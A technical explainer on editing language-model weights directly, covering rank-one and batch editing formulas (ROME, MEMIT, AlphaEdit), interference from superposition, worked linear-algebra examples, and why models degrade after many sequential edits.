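# Which limits of neural network weight editing come from current tools, and which are fundamental

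## What is weight editing, and when is a limit on it fundamental?

Weight editing means changing chosen parameters of a trained neural network directly, by calculation or by reasoning, without running a training process on it. Researchers usually do this because retraining a language model to fix one fault, such as an outdated fact or a tendency to fall into loops, would cost far more than the fix is worth. They look for the parameters responsible and rewrite them. But edits often damage other knowledge, fail to update the consequences of a new fact, or add no new ability. Some of these failures come from crude methods. Others may come from the way developers train networks, or from obstacles that no editing method could overcome.

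### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in *layers*. In the simplest case a layer takes a vector h (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix W and adds a second vector, the bias b:

h′ = Wh + b

The entries of W and b are the *weights*, or parameters, which stay the same for every input. The vectors that pass through the layers are the *activations*, which depend on the input.

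Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token, called the *residual stream*, from the first layer to the last. Each block of layers computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Attention blocks move information between tokens. *MLP blocks* ("multilayer perceptron"; many papers write FFN, "feed-forward network") process each token's vector separately. One matrix expands the vector, a simple nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix brings the result back to the original size. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, follow earlier work in treating that second matrix as a lookup table. The vector entering it is a *key*, which identifies a stored item, and the vector leaving it is the *value* for that key. Many methods for editing facts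 change this matrix.

The weights normally come from *gradient training*. A training program runs the network on an example, measures the error in its output, and works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced that error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over a huge number of examples. Nobody picks the individual weights. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) points out that, for a given architecture (the kinds of layers and their sizes), the weights fully specify what the network does on every possible input.

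### Editing and its neighbours

Fine-tuning continues gradient training, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular version that needs fewer computing resources, freezes W during training and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to W. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed vector to the activations while the network runs. External memory keeps new facts in a separate store, often as plain text, and a retrieval step adds the relevant ones to the model's input when a question comes in.

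The algebra blurs some of these lines. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write fine-tuning, LoRA and steering as a single formula,

h′ = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

where m₁ and m₂ set the strength of the change. Steering is the case in which ΔW is zero. Adding a vector to a layer's output has exactly the same effect as changing the bias, so a steering vector that someone leaves on for good amounts to a small weight edit. It is a blunt one, because the shift is the same for every input. The effect of ΔW depends on h, and so an edit to the matrix can act strongly on one key and weakly on the rest. What separates editing from fine-tuning does not appear in the formula at all: the two can produce the same ΔW, and they differ in how somebody arrived at it.

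The *editor* is whatever decides how to change the weights. It may be a formula, as in the methods that *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) classes as "locate-then-edit". These methods find the weights a fact seems to depend on, then calculate a correction to them. In the paper's "meta-learning" class, the editor is a second network that has learned from many earlier edits what a good correction looks like. A person can also be the editor, and so can an AI model, a practice that *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) named weight-space programming.

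Editing is probably the wrong tool for someone who only wants a chatbot to give up-to-date answers. Ren and colleagues compared editing methods with a simple retrieval baseline, and retrieval did better in every condition they tried. The comparison covers only existing methods and doesn't explain why editing did worse.

### Four measures of an edit

One common request in editing datasets is to make the model believe that the Space Needle is in London, an example that *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) also discusses. Ren and colleagues define four scores, each measured as a share of test prompts.

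- *Reliability* is the share of the edited prompts themselves that now get the new answer. "The Space Needle is in" should continue with "London".
- *Generalization* is the same share for paraphrases, such as "Which city is home to the Space Needle?"
- *Locality* is the share of unrelated prompts on which the edited model answers as the original did. The Eiffel Tower should stay in Paris. The comparison is with the old model and not with the truth, so an old mistake that survives the edit counts as a success.
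- *Portability* is the share of downstream questions that come out right, including questions that use another name for the subject, reverse the relation or need a further step of reasoning. The Space Needle should now be in the United Kingdom.

High scores on single edits can mislead. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) calls locality necessary but insufficient, because many edits that each look clean can together wipe out earlier edits or weaken safety-relevant behaviour. *Sequential editing*, which applies many edits to the same network one after another, is therefore a harder test than any single edit. Some evaluators also penalize damage to general ability. In *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a benchmark of 42 tasks for AI editors, a 10 percent drop on a held-out test lowers the editor's score by 20 percent.

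Low scores can also mislead. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports that several older editing methods generalized unexpectedly well when experimenters applied them to the latest models and talked to those models as ordinary chatbot users do. The standard tests ask directly for a consequence of the edit, by having the model complete a compound question it has never seen. A poor portability score may therefore be partly due to the form of the test.

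### Whatever training can reach, an edit can reach

Suppose a network has P weights. Any setting of them is a point θ in a space of P dimensions. Training starts at some point θ₀ and ends at another, θ₁. Now consider the edit

Δ = θ₁ − θ₀

Suppose training would change a network's starting weights by Δ. Adding Δ directly to those weights gives the same network, with the same behaviour on every input. The definition of an edit allows this, because an edit can set the weights to any values. So for a fixed architecture, editing can reach every weight setting that training can reach.

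The argument depends on being able to edit any of the weights. A method that changes only one matrix, or a tiny fraction of the weights, cannot produce every possible setting of them, but this restriction comes from the method and could be removed. The argument also depends on the architecture staying fixed, since adding layers makes a different network.

An editor can also write down weight settings that training has trouble finding. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) describes a toy language in which every sequence is one symbol repeated. Hand-picked weights can bring a transformer's error on this language arbitrarily close to zero, for any number of symbols. But when a transformer with 106 million parameters, excluding embeddings, was trained on 41 million tokens of the language, learning became harder as the vocabulary grew from 1,024 symbols to 131,072. Similarly, *Understanding the Parameter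 Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers starting from random weights cannot learn PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones, once the inputs are long enough. Papailiopoulos, who maintains a public contest for the smallest transformer that can add ten-digit numbers, therefore keeps trained and hand-coded entries separate. A hand-coded entry proves that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would find the weights.

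If an editor can reach any setting of the weights, a limit that binds every editor must have another source. There may be no setting of this many weights that produces the requested behavior. One may exist, but finding it may take too much computation or require information that nobody involved has. Or the request may be so vague that no setting counts as the right one.

### The objection that this is training by another name

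A sceptic will object that if the only way to obtain Δ is to train the network and subtract the original weights from the trained ones, then "editing" is just a trivial last step of training.

The sceptic is right about that particular Δ, and nobody should count such a copy as an achievement of editing. But the argument uses the copy only to show that good weights exist, not that anyone can find them without training. The objection shifts the question from whether an edit can reach good weights to how to find that edit, and most of the interesting limits are on finding it.

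Not every edit is a copy of trained weights, either. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, to write the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout, in one reply and without being able to run code. The three networks it wrote scored 514, 550 and 307 points. In the network from the original experiment by Takehi and colleagues, only 815 of the 20,486 weights differ from zero, and some are as large as 1,000. A trained network with the same layout has almost no zeros, a median weight of 0.08 and no weight above 9, so Astra did not reproduce a training result.

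An editor that changes some weights, runs the network, keeps whatever helped and tries again falls between editing and training, because it optimizes against feedback even if it never computes a gradient. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit which improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. Researchers set different rules for what counts as editing. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) rules out gradient training and any fitting on data. Marasini and colleagues meter every run of the network, and a run that their audit flags for gradient descent scores zero unless a human reviewer clears it. The choice of rule doesn't affect the reachability argument, but it matters a good deal to any claim that editing takes less compute than training, since an editor that needs thousands of trial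 runs loses much of that advantage.

### Six kinds of limit

A *feature* is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations. *Superposition* means representing more features than there are dimensions. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with three neurons, which can represent three features in perpendicular directions but can represent six only in directions that are not quite perpendicular. Features are *entangled* when they share weights, so that changing one changes others. *Interference* is the unwanted change that an edit makes to the network's response on other inputs.

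The mildest obstacle is a *limit of the method*, which a better editor can overcome when editing the same weights. Goworek and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, the Breakout task with the same network architecture and blank starting weights as Astra, and its network scored 14. A single success by any editor shows that an obstacle is of this kind, but even many failures do little to show that it isn't.

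A *limit of the network* comes from a network's particular weights, and different training or a different architecture would have avoided it. Entangled features are the standard candidate. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis by Guo (2026), offers a proof that no edit can be both perfectly general and perfectly local once a matrix stores more features than it has dimensions. Guo puts the limit for Meta's language model Llama-2 7B at about 13 edits and writes that no engineering trick can get around it. However, the proof covers only a single linear map, and Guo grants that networks whose training disentangled their features may do better, which matters more than the number 13. To show that an obstacle is a limit of the network, someone should train a comparable network differently and check that the same edit then works cleanly. Even then, the limit applies only to edits that keep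 most of the old weights, since an editor who had the better network's weights could simply write them in.

A *limit of size* means that no editing or training method can succeed with a given number of parameters. Establishing one requires a proof that covers every possible weight setting. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) comes close for the task of telling whether a chain of links joins two points in a graph. A simplified transformer with L layers can solve this task on every graph of diameter up to 3^L, where the diameter is the longest of the shortest routes between points. But for any choice of nonnegative weights, it fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1. Two layers can therefore handle every graph of diameter up to 9, but not every graph of diameter 10. The theorem as stated does not cover negative weights, which an editor could write.

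Sometimes good weights exist but finding them takes too much computation, which is a *limit of search*. For 21 of the 42 tasks in WeightBench, Marasini and colleagues built the reference solution with privileged access that the AI editors did not have, such as gradient fitting on sample prompts. They note that such a solution proves that good weights exist but does not guarantee that data-free analysis could find them. Strong evidence for a limit of search would be a known solution and a proof that finding it is intractable. Failure by today's editors is weaker evidence, and on these tasks it is also ambiguous, because the editors lacked data as well as time.

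Lack of data is a *limit of information*, meaning that the edit needs knowledge that neither the editor nor the network has. Goworek and colleagues also had Astra write a network to recognize handwritten digits without seeing any images. It got 49.6 percent right on average. Training the same architecture on 60,000 images gave 96.7 percent, so the network's size was not the problem. Even comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gave 82.0 percent. One way to test for a limit of information is to give the same editor the missing data and see whether it then succeeds. Nobody ran that test here, so part of the gap may still be due to Astra's lack of skill.

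The last kind of limit is the *limit of the request*, where the instruction does not settle what the edited network should do. Hase and colleagues imagine an edit which says that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, without saying whether both are now American or both Canadian. If well-informed people with plenty of time cannot work out the right answers, the problem is in the request and no editing method can fix it. If they can and the edit still fails, the failure has some other cause. Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which a probability calculation supplies the right answer after each edit, and the edits they tested still generalized poorly.

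Limits of size, information and the request are fundamental, at least until someone enlarges the network, supplies the facts or clarifies the instruction. A limit of search is fundamental only relative to a budget of computation. Researchers in the field use the word more loosely. Hu and colleagues call superposition "the fundamental reason" that repeated editing fails, arguing that interference would vanish if all the stored keys were perpendicular (after a rescaling that evens out their spread). Whether superposition is fundamental in the sense used here depends on whether a network of that size could hold the same knowledge without it, which their derivation does not settle. If it could, the obstacle is a limit of the network, and better training would remove it; otherwise, it is a limit of size.

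## Why does changing one fact in a network disturb others?

A language model uses the same weight matrix to recall many facts. Changing the matrix to edit one fact also changes what it returns for others, unless the editor chooses the change carefully. Hu and colleagues argue that in a network with superposition, even a carefully chosen change disturbs other facts. Their argument uses linear algebra, and most of it can be shown in two dimensions.

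### The MLP as an associative memory

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) investigated where a language model looks up a fact. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual prompts, then repeated each run with random noise added to the subject's name. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then kept the noise but restored one internal vector at a time to its value from the original run. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLP blocks contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

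Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall what the model knows about a subject. They modelled the lookup table in such a block, its second matrix W, as a *linear associative memory*, an idea from 1972: Wkⱼ ≈ vⱼ for the key kⱼ and value vⱼ of every stored item j. Write the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V, and this becomes WK ≈ V. If no matrix fits every pair exactly, the best W is the one with the smallest total squared error, and calculus gives the condition it meets:

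WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The key for a fact is the vector that enters W at the last token of the subject's name. In "The Space Needle is in", the model computes that vector before it processes "is in", so the key identifies the Space Needle but contains no information about what is being asked. The same value therefore has to work for questions about its city, its height and its architect.

### The rank-one edit

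The method that Meng and colleagues built on this picture is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The new matrix W′ must return a new value v* for the key k. Among all the matrices that do so, ROME takes the one with the smallest total squared error on the stored items. The usual technique for finding a minimum under a constraint (Lagrange multipliers) adds one term to the condition above, with a vector Λ still to be found:

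W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the old condition leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, where C is short for KKᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of C gives the edit, and requiring W′k = v* then fixes Λ:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

- k is the key of the edited fact. ROME averages it over 50 short random texts placed in front of the subject's name.
- v* is the new value. ROME finds it by gradient descent on the output vector itself, with the weights frozen, until the model gives the new answer.
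- v* − Wk is the change the edit should make to the output. It is called δ from here on.
- C records which directions the protected keys use, and how heavily. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text.
- C⁻¹k is the edited key, turned away from the directions that the protected keys use most.
- ᵀ turns a column into a row. Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ is thus a column times a row, a whole matrix made from two vectors, which is what "rank one" means.

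The edit adds a multiple of δ to the matrix's output for any incoming key. That multiple is the product of the row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k) and the incoming key. It is exactly 1 for k, and ideally it would be 0 for every protected key.

*Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) sets up the same problem but uses the old outputs WK as the target instead of V. This gives the same formula, so ROME does not require training to have found the best possible W.

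Meng and colleagues used ROME to edit 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After every edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and it also did so on 96.4 percent of rephrased prompts. They also tested prompts about nearby subjects that share the old answer and should keep it. The unedited model gave the true answer the higher probability on 78.1 percent of these prompts, and the edited model on 75.4 percent, so a single ROME edit does small but measurable harm to facts about nearby subjects. Fine-tuning one layer instead lowered the figure to 40.4 percent.

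### Many edits in one step

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the formula to batches, in a method they named MEMIT. Let K₀ and V₀ hold the old keys and values, and K₁ and V₁ the new ones. The best matrix for both sets together meets the condition

(W + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ

Subtracting the old condition, WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ, and solving for Δ gives

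Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here R = V₁ − WK₁ holds the requested changes, one column per edit, and C₀ stands for K₀K₀ᵀ. In practice, C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of text, multiplied by a weight λ that sets how much the old items count relative to the new ones. A typical λ is 15,000. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, MEMIT spreads the change over six layers.

As Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) showed in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, the two methods pursue the same goal, and ROME insists on the new value where MEMIT accepts an approximation. With a single edit, MEMIT's formula reduces to

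Δ = δ(C₀⁻¹k)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀC₀⁻¹k)

This is ROME's edit with 1 added to the denominator. It uses the same detector but falls somewhat short of v*, and its effect on other facts shrinks by the same factor.

Researchers dispute what these edits do to the stored fact. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), ROME and MEMIT leave the fact in place and divert the model's attention so that the model no longer retrieves it. A sparse mask trained on a small set of edits recovered the original answers for facts outside that set. The algebra of leaks holds either way, because it concerns only what the matrix returns for a given key.

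### The interference term

Feed some other key kⱼ into a matrix that ROME has edited, and the output moves by p(k, kⱼ) times δ, where

p(k, kⱼ) = (kᵀC⁻¹kⱼ) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Hu and colleagues measure the superposition between two pieces of knowledge with p, the dot product of their keys after *whitening*, scaled so that a key's p with itself is 1. Whitening multiplies every key by C^(−1/2). This stretches the directions in which the protected keys have little spread and shrinks those in which they have a lot, until their spread is equal in all directions. An edit leaves the other item where it was if p is 0, and moves it exactly as far as the edited item if p is 1. The value of p can depend on which of the two items is edited. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an edit to "Mac OS X 10.1" would pass 94 percent of the change on to "Windows 8.1", while an edit to "Windows 8.1" would pass 82 percent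 back.

Over a series of edits, the disturbances add up:

disturbance to item j = Σᵢ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ

Each δᵢ is the difference between the new value and what the matrix returned just before edit i. For one of the model's original facts, the sum includes every edit. For an edited fact, it includes only the edits made afterward, so the newest edit is intact and the oldest is usually the most disturbed.

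Hu and colleagues write that this interference grows linearly and tends to infinity, which would follow if the contributions all had the same sign. But their own measurements put the average of p near zero, and contributions with random signs largely cancel. A hundred contributions of 1 percent add up to 100 percent if they all have the same sign, but to roughly 10 percent if their signs are random. We can't tell from the formula alone which happens in a real model, though long runs of ROME edits did make GPT-J forget unrelated facts.

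### A worked example

Suppose C is the identity matrix, so that whitening changes nothing and ROME's detector is the edited key itself. The edited key is k = (1, 0) and one protected key is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. The detector therefore gives 0.6 for the protected key, and the protected item's output receives 60 percent of the change made to the edited item's output.

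A better detector is easy to find. Take k and remove the part that lies along the protected key:

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The result is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), so its dot product with that vector is 0. Its dot product with k is only 0.64, so we divide the result by 0.64 to get (1, −0.75), which raises the dot product with k to 1. An edit with this detector makes the full change to the edited item and leaves the protected one unchanged.

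Protecting a key makes the edit larger. The vector (1, −0.75) has length 1.25, so the norm of the new edit is 1.25 times that of the plain one. The added component affects unprotected keys. For the key (0, 1), the plain edit leaks none of the change, whereas the new one leaks 75 percent of it with the sign reversed.

Protecting (0, 1) as well makes an exact edit impossible. A detector (a, b) must give 1 for the edited key, so a = 1, and 0 for (0, 1), so b = 0. But then it gives 0.6 for (0.6, 0.8), which should also get 0. A compromise can still reduce the total disturbance. The detector (1, −0.29) leaks 37 percent onto (0.6, 0.8) and −29 percent onto (0, 1). Its squared leaks sum to 0.22, compared with 0.36 for the plain edit, (1, 0), and 0.56 for (1, −0.75).

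The original 60 percent leak came partly from the choice of C. If C is computed from the two keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) instead of being the identity, ROME's formula produces the detector (1, −0.75) on its own, and p drops to 0, even though the angle between the raw keys hasn't changed. This works for any set of keys in which none is a weighted sum of the others, because whitening them with their own C makes them perpendicular. So p depends on both the two facts and the text that supplies the protected keys. *Moir* (2026) describes choosing that text as choosing how to measure distance among activations.

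### Measured overlap

Hu and colleagues measured p in eleven models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and GPT-J families. They chose 128 facts that every model could complete correctly, recorded the keys in each layer and computed the overlap of every pair, estimating C from Wikipedia. They found overlap in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero, with a heavy tail of much larger ones. Within a family, larger models had a sharper peak at zero and "cleaner" tables of overlaps, which Hu and colleagues interpreted as weaker superposition.

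The comparison between sizes used kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and a few extreme values. Kurtosis is a poor measure of how much overlap there is, because it would stay the same if every overlap were ten times larger, and a few near-duplicates can raise it.

The first layer of GPT-J looks like such a case. Seven pairs of facts there have an overlap of 1.00, and the next highest value is 0.13. Hu and colleagues suggest that the facts in each pair are closely related in meaning, although they find it odd that "Mac OS X 10.1" and "Windows 8.1" are among them. The overlap more likely comes from shared last tokens. GPT-J runs attention and MLP in parallel, so by the equations that Meng and colleagues give for MEMIT, its first MLP block receives information only from the current token. The two names in each pair end the same way, as in "Mayakovsky" and "Bukovsky"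 or "10.1" and "8.1". If their last tokens are identical, so are their keys. Editing a later layer, where the model has processed the whole name, can avoid these collisions, although Hu and colleagues found other overlaps there.

Two more of their findings suggest that overlap doesn't come only from having too few dimensions. The Llama-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, showed more overlap than much smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models, so architecture or training must matter too. These layers could also hold 128 keys without any overlap, since a key has 11,008 entries in Llama-2 7B (Li and Chu, 2025, *AdaEdit*) and 16,384 in GPT-J.

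### Does superposition rule out a lossless edit?

An edit to one matrix can produce exactly the desired output for one key, without changing the outputs for a set of protected keys, if and only if the edited key is not a weighted sum of the protected keys. Overlapping keys can meet this condition. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6, but neither is a multiple of the other, so the output for one can be changed without affecting the other. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that when features share directions, "modifying one inevitably perturbs others".

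Guo's theorem, which compares the number of features with the number of dimensions, comes closer to predicting when an edit must disturb other facts. The comparison gives the right answer for keys scattered in all directions, but it can fail for keys with more structure. For example, if three protected keys lie in a plane in three-dimensional space and the edited key points out of that plane, there are four features in three dimensions, but the edited fact can still change without disturbing the others.

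In practice, though, C typically has full rank, as *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) notes, which means that the protected keys span the whole space. MEMIT protects the keys of about 44 million tokens per layer, and *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that C is invertible once there are as many independent keys as a key has entries. Every possible key is then a weighted sum of protected ones, so any change to W alters the output for at least one protected key. This holds for any method that edits only W. Even "null-space" methods, which confine edits to directions that protected keys hardly use, can only make the changes to protected outputs small.

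So Hu and colleagues are right that a lossless edit of such a layer is impossible, but the reason is the span of the protected keys and not their overlap. How small the error can get is a separate question, and ROME's formula gives an answer. The sum of the squared leaks over all the protected keys is

|δ|² / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

and no other edit of that matrix that fully delivers v* can have a lower sum. For an edited key that is typical of the protected ones, this works out to an average squared leak of |δ|²/d per protected key, where d is the number of entries in a key. The typical leak is then 1/√d of the requested change, or 1/80 in GPT-2 XL and 1/128 in GPT-J. A bound quoted in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) leads to the same figure from another direction: among any unit vectors in d dimensions, the average squared overlap, counting each vector with itself, is at least 1/d.

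The leak of about 1 percent is an average over ordinary text, most of it unrelated to the edited fact. Hu and colleagues found heavy tails, so a few items can receive far more than the average.

The impossibility also applies only to changes within one linear layer. Suppose we add a unit to the example with two protected keys. The unit computes max(0, x₁ − 0.6), where x₁ is the first entry of the incoming key, so it outputs 0.4 for the edited key (1, 0) and 0 for the protected keys (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Connecting it to the output with weight δ/0.4 makes the edit that no change to the matrix could make. The first half of an MLP block consists of units much like this one, so an editor who may change both halves can make some edits that are impossible by changing one matrix, provided that a unit is free or can be added.

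Interference can also be reduced by adjusting the requested changes, the δs. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) show in *Capacity Allocation at the Source* that the interaction of two edits equals the overlap of their detectors times the overlap of their δs, so edits with similar keys don't reinforce each other if their δs are perpendicular. They therefore penalize large or numerous entries in δ while computing v*, so that each edit touches fewer output entries. In tests with 2,000 edits in one batch, this improved on MEMIT. Li and Chu found that they could delete 80 percent of the entries in MEMIT's weight changes without hurting the performance of 500 edits. Some of the interference in existing methods is thus unnecessary. A sparser δ makes the leaks from many edits less likely to add up in the same direction, although each edit still leaks p times δ.

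### Overlap that an edit needs

Making every pair of keys perpendicular would stop an edit from carrying over to other phrasings of the same fact. "The Space Needle is in" and "Which city is home to the Space Needle?" produce slightly different keys, and an edit made with the first reaches the second only because the two keys overlap. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Before whitening, keys for the same subject in different phrasings had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.92, where 1 means the same direction. For different subjects, the average was 0.04.

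Whitening can spoil this arrangement because it stretches rarely used directions, and a small difference between two phrasings may lie along one of them. Liu and colleagues studied edits that change several facts about one subject, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters. Those facts share a key, so a single value must produce all the new answers, which makes it fragile. The model lost the new answers after a random disturbance of about 23 units, compared with 93 for an isolated fact. With the usual C, rephrasing the question shifted the output by about 26 units, enough to break the edit. Replacing C with the identity reduced the shift to about 17 units.

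Liu and colleagues conclude that C is redundant because the keys for different subjects are already nearly perpendicular. That conclusion seems premature. With keys of equal length, an average similarity of 0.04 still means that about 4 percent of an edit leaks to other subjects, and the average doesn't show how similar the closest pairs are. Their result does show that protecting other facts can conflict with reaching paraphrases.

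Overlap between different features can also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that when features often occur together, a network can arrange them so that the interference between them strengthens the signal. Separating such features before an edit could therefore weaken that signal.

### How a small leak can do harm

Ren and colleagues explain the damage differently, by comparing the change an edit makes with how much a layer's output normally varies in each direction. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest direction has a singular value (a measure of that variation) of about 4,900, and the weakest has one below 0.0001. A change that is trivial relative to normal variation along the strongest direction would therefore be enormous along the weakest. A single edit often changed the output by more than its normal variation in many directions.

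Ren and colleagues do not assume that the weak directions carry meaning, so a huge relative change along one of them may do no harm if later layers ignore it. The mechanism also only amplifies an existing leak, because an input whose key has zero overlap with the edited key keeps its old output in every direction. The two accounts are therefore compatible. Overlap determines how much of an edit reaches an unrelated input, and weak directions could explain why even a 1 percent leak sometimes matters.

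## Why do networks break down after many edits, and can better methods prevent it?

A single ROME edit did little measurable harm to other facts, but long series of edits with early methods severely damaged models. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) reports that models edited with ROME or MEMIT lose much of their general ability after a few hundred sequential edits. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues made 1,000 edits, one at a time, to each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT then gave the new answer to at most 0.2 percent of the edited questions.

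In such a series, new edits disturb old ones, and the model loses abilities unrelated to the edited facts. Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits to Llama-3-8B in five batches of 20. Scores on the first batch fell sharply as later batches were added, and the later batches were less successful even when first added. *Moir* cites work in which sequential MEMIT edits reduced mathematical problem-solving performance to zero.

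The decline is uneven. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied 20 rounds of 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3. Edit success and general ability held up for about ten rounds, then dropped quickly and were almost gone by round 20.

### A single edit that breaks a model

A single ROME edit can ruin a model. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, edited GPT2-XL to complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica". The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose 50-fold. Two similar edits, one placing Sri Lanka south of Australia and the other making Paris the capital of Germany, did no such harm.

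The cause is the denominator of ROME's formula, kᵀC⁻¹k. When both k's are the same vector, this number is always positive. But the original code used two versions of the key, one averaged over prompts with random text in front and one from the bare prompt. The two are usually similar, but "China" is a single token at the start of its prompt, so attention has no earlier tokens to mix in, and the bare key is quite different from the averaged one. The denominator can then be close to zero, and dividing by it produces an enormous edit. In the China case, the denominator and the size of the edit were each about three orders of magnitude outside their normal range. "Sri Lanka" has more than one token, and "Germany" was in the middle of its prompt ("The capital of Germany is"), so neither edit had this problem.

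This is a bug, and a corrected version called R-ROME uses the keys consistently. But Yang and colleagues used R-ROME in their 1,000-edit test, so the faulty denominator can't have ruined those models.

### Steering edits away from protected keys

The leaks from one item to another are an obvious suspect. AlphaEdit, which its developers presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, tries to stop them with a projection. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, give its formula as

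Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

As in MEMIT, R holds the requested changes and K₁ holds the keys of the new edits. Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, which MEMIT's formula does not protect. The matrix P removes any part of a vector that lies along the directions used by the protected keys, K₀. If it did so perfectly, PK₀ would be zero and no protected output would change. The identity matrix I discourages large changes.

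In a real layer, the protected keys use every direction to some degree, so AlphaEdit treats the least-used directions as if they were unused. Its guarantee that edits won't change the layer's outputs for protected keys holds only for an exact null space, as *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out. With an estimated null space, edits still change those outputs, and the changes build up over a series of edits.

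Cao and colleagues measured how strongly the detector of one edit responds to the keys of other edits in GPT2-XL. The response was much weaker with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT, yet AlphaEdit's performance still fell as edits accumulated. They define the noise on edit e as

‖Σᵢ Δᵢkₑ‖² − ‖Δₑkₑ‖²

which is the squared size of everything all the edits do to its key, minus what edit e alone was supposed to do. AlphaEdit reduces the unwanted detector responses in this sum but does nothing about output changes that point the same way. Their own method, DeltaEdit, watches the accumulated disturbance. When it passes a moving threshold, the method confines the new output change to directions that past edits have used little. This improved editing performance by 16.8 percent over the strongest rival. The restriction bars at most three quarters of the output directions, so some overlap has to return eventually.

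The number of edits AlphaEdit can make before it fails depends heavily on the model and the data. Gupta and colleagues put the limit at about 3,000 edits. Llama 3 kept some general ability until about 8,000 edits in tests by Zhang and colleagues. After 20,000 edits from ZsRE, a dataset of factual questions, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 still gave 86 percent of the new answers, but Mistral-7B gave none.

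### Layers that drown out the rest

The final vector in the residual stream is the sum of all the blocks' outputs, so if a few outputs grow much larger than the others, they determine the result. Gupta and colleagues found this in Llama-3-8B after 10,000 edits to layers 4 to 8. With MEMIT, the norm of the edited matrices (the square root of the sum of their squared entries) grew more than tenfold. Layer 8's share of the total size of all the block outputs rose from about 1 percent to almost 40 percent, and the edited layers together accounted for 85 percent. With AlphaEdit, the norms only doubled, and layer 8's share rose to 7 percent.

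They call this "importance hacking". An edit succeeds partly because its layer's output has grown large enough to override the other layers, and the model loses whatever those layers were contributing. Benz and colleagues observed a result consistent with this after a single edit. Unedited GPT2-XL began to favour South Africa as Elon Musk's birthplace only around layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the top candidate by layer 24. The earlier answer shows that the model wasn't retrieving the new fact the way it retrieved the old one, though it doesn't prove that the edited layer's output was too large.

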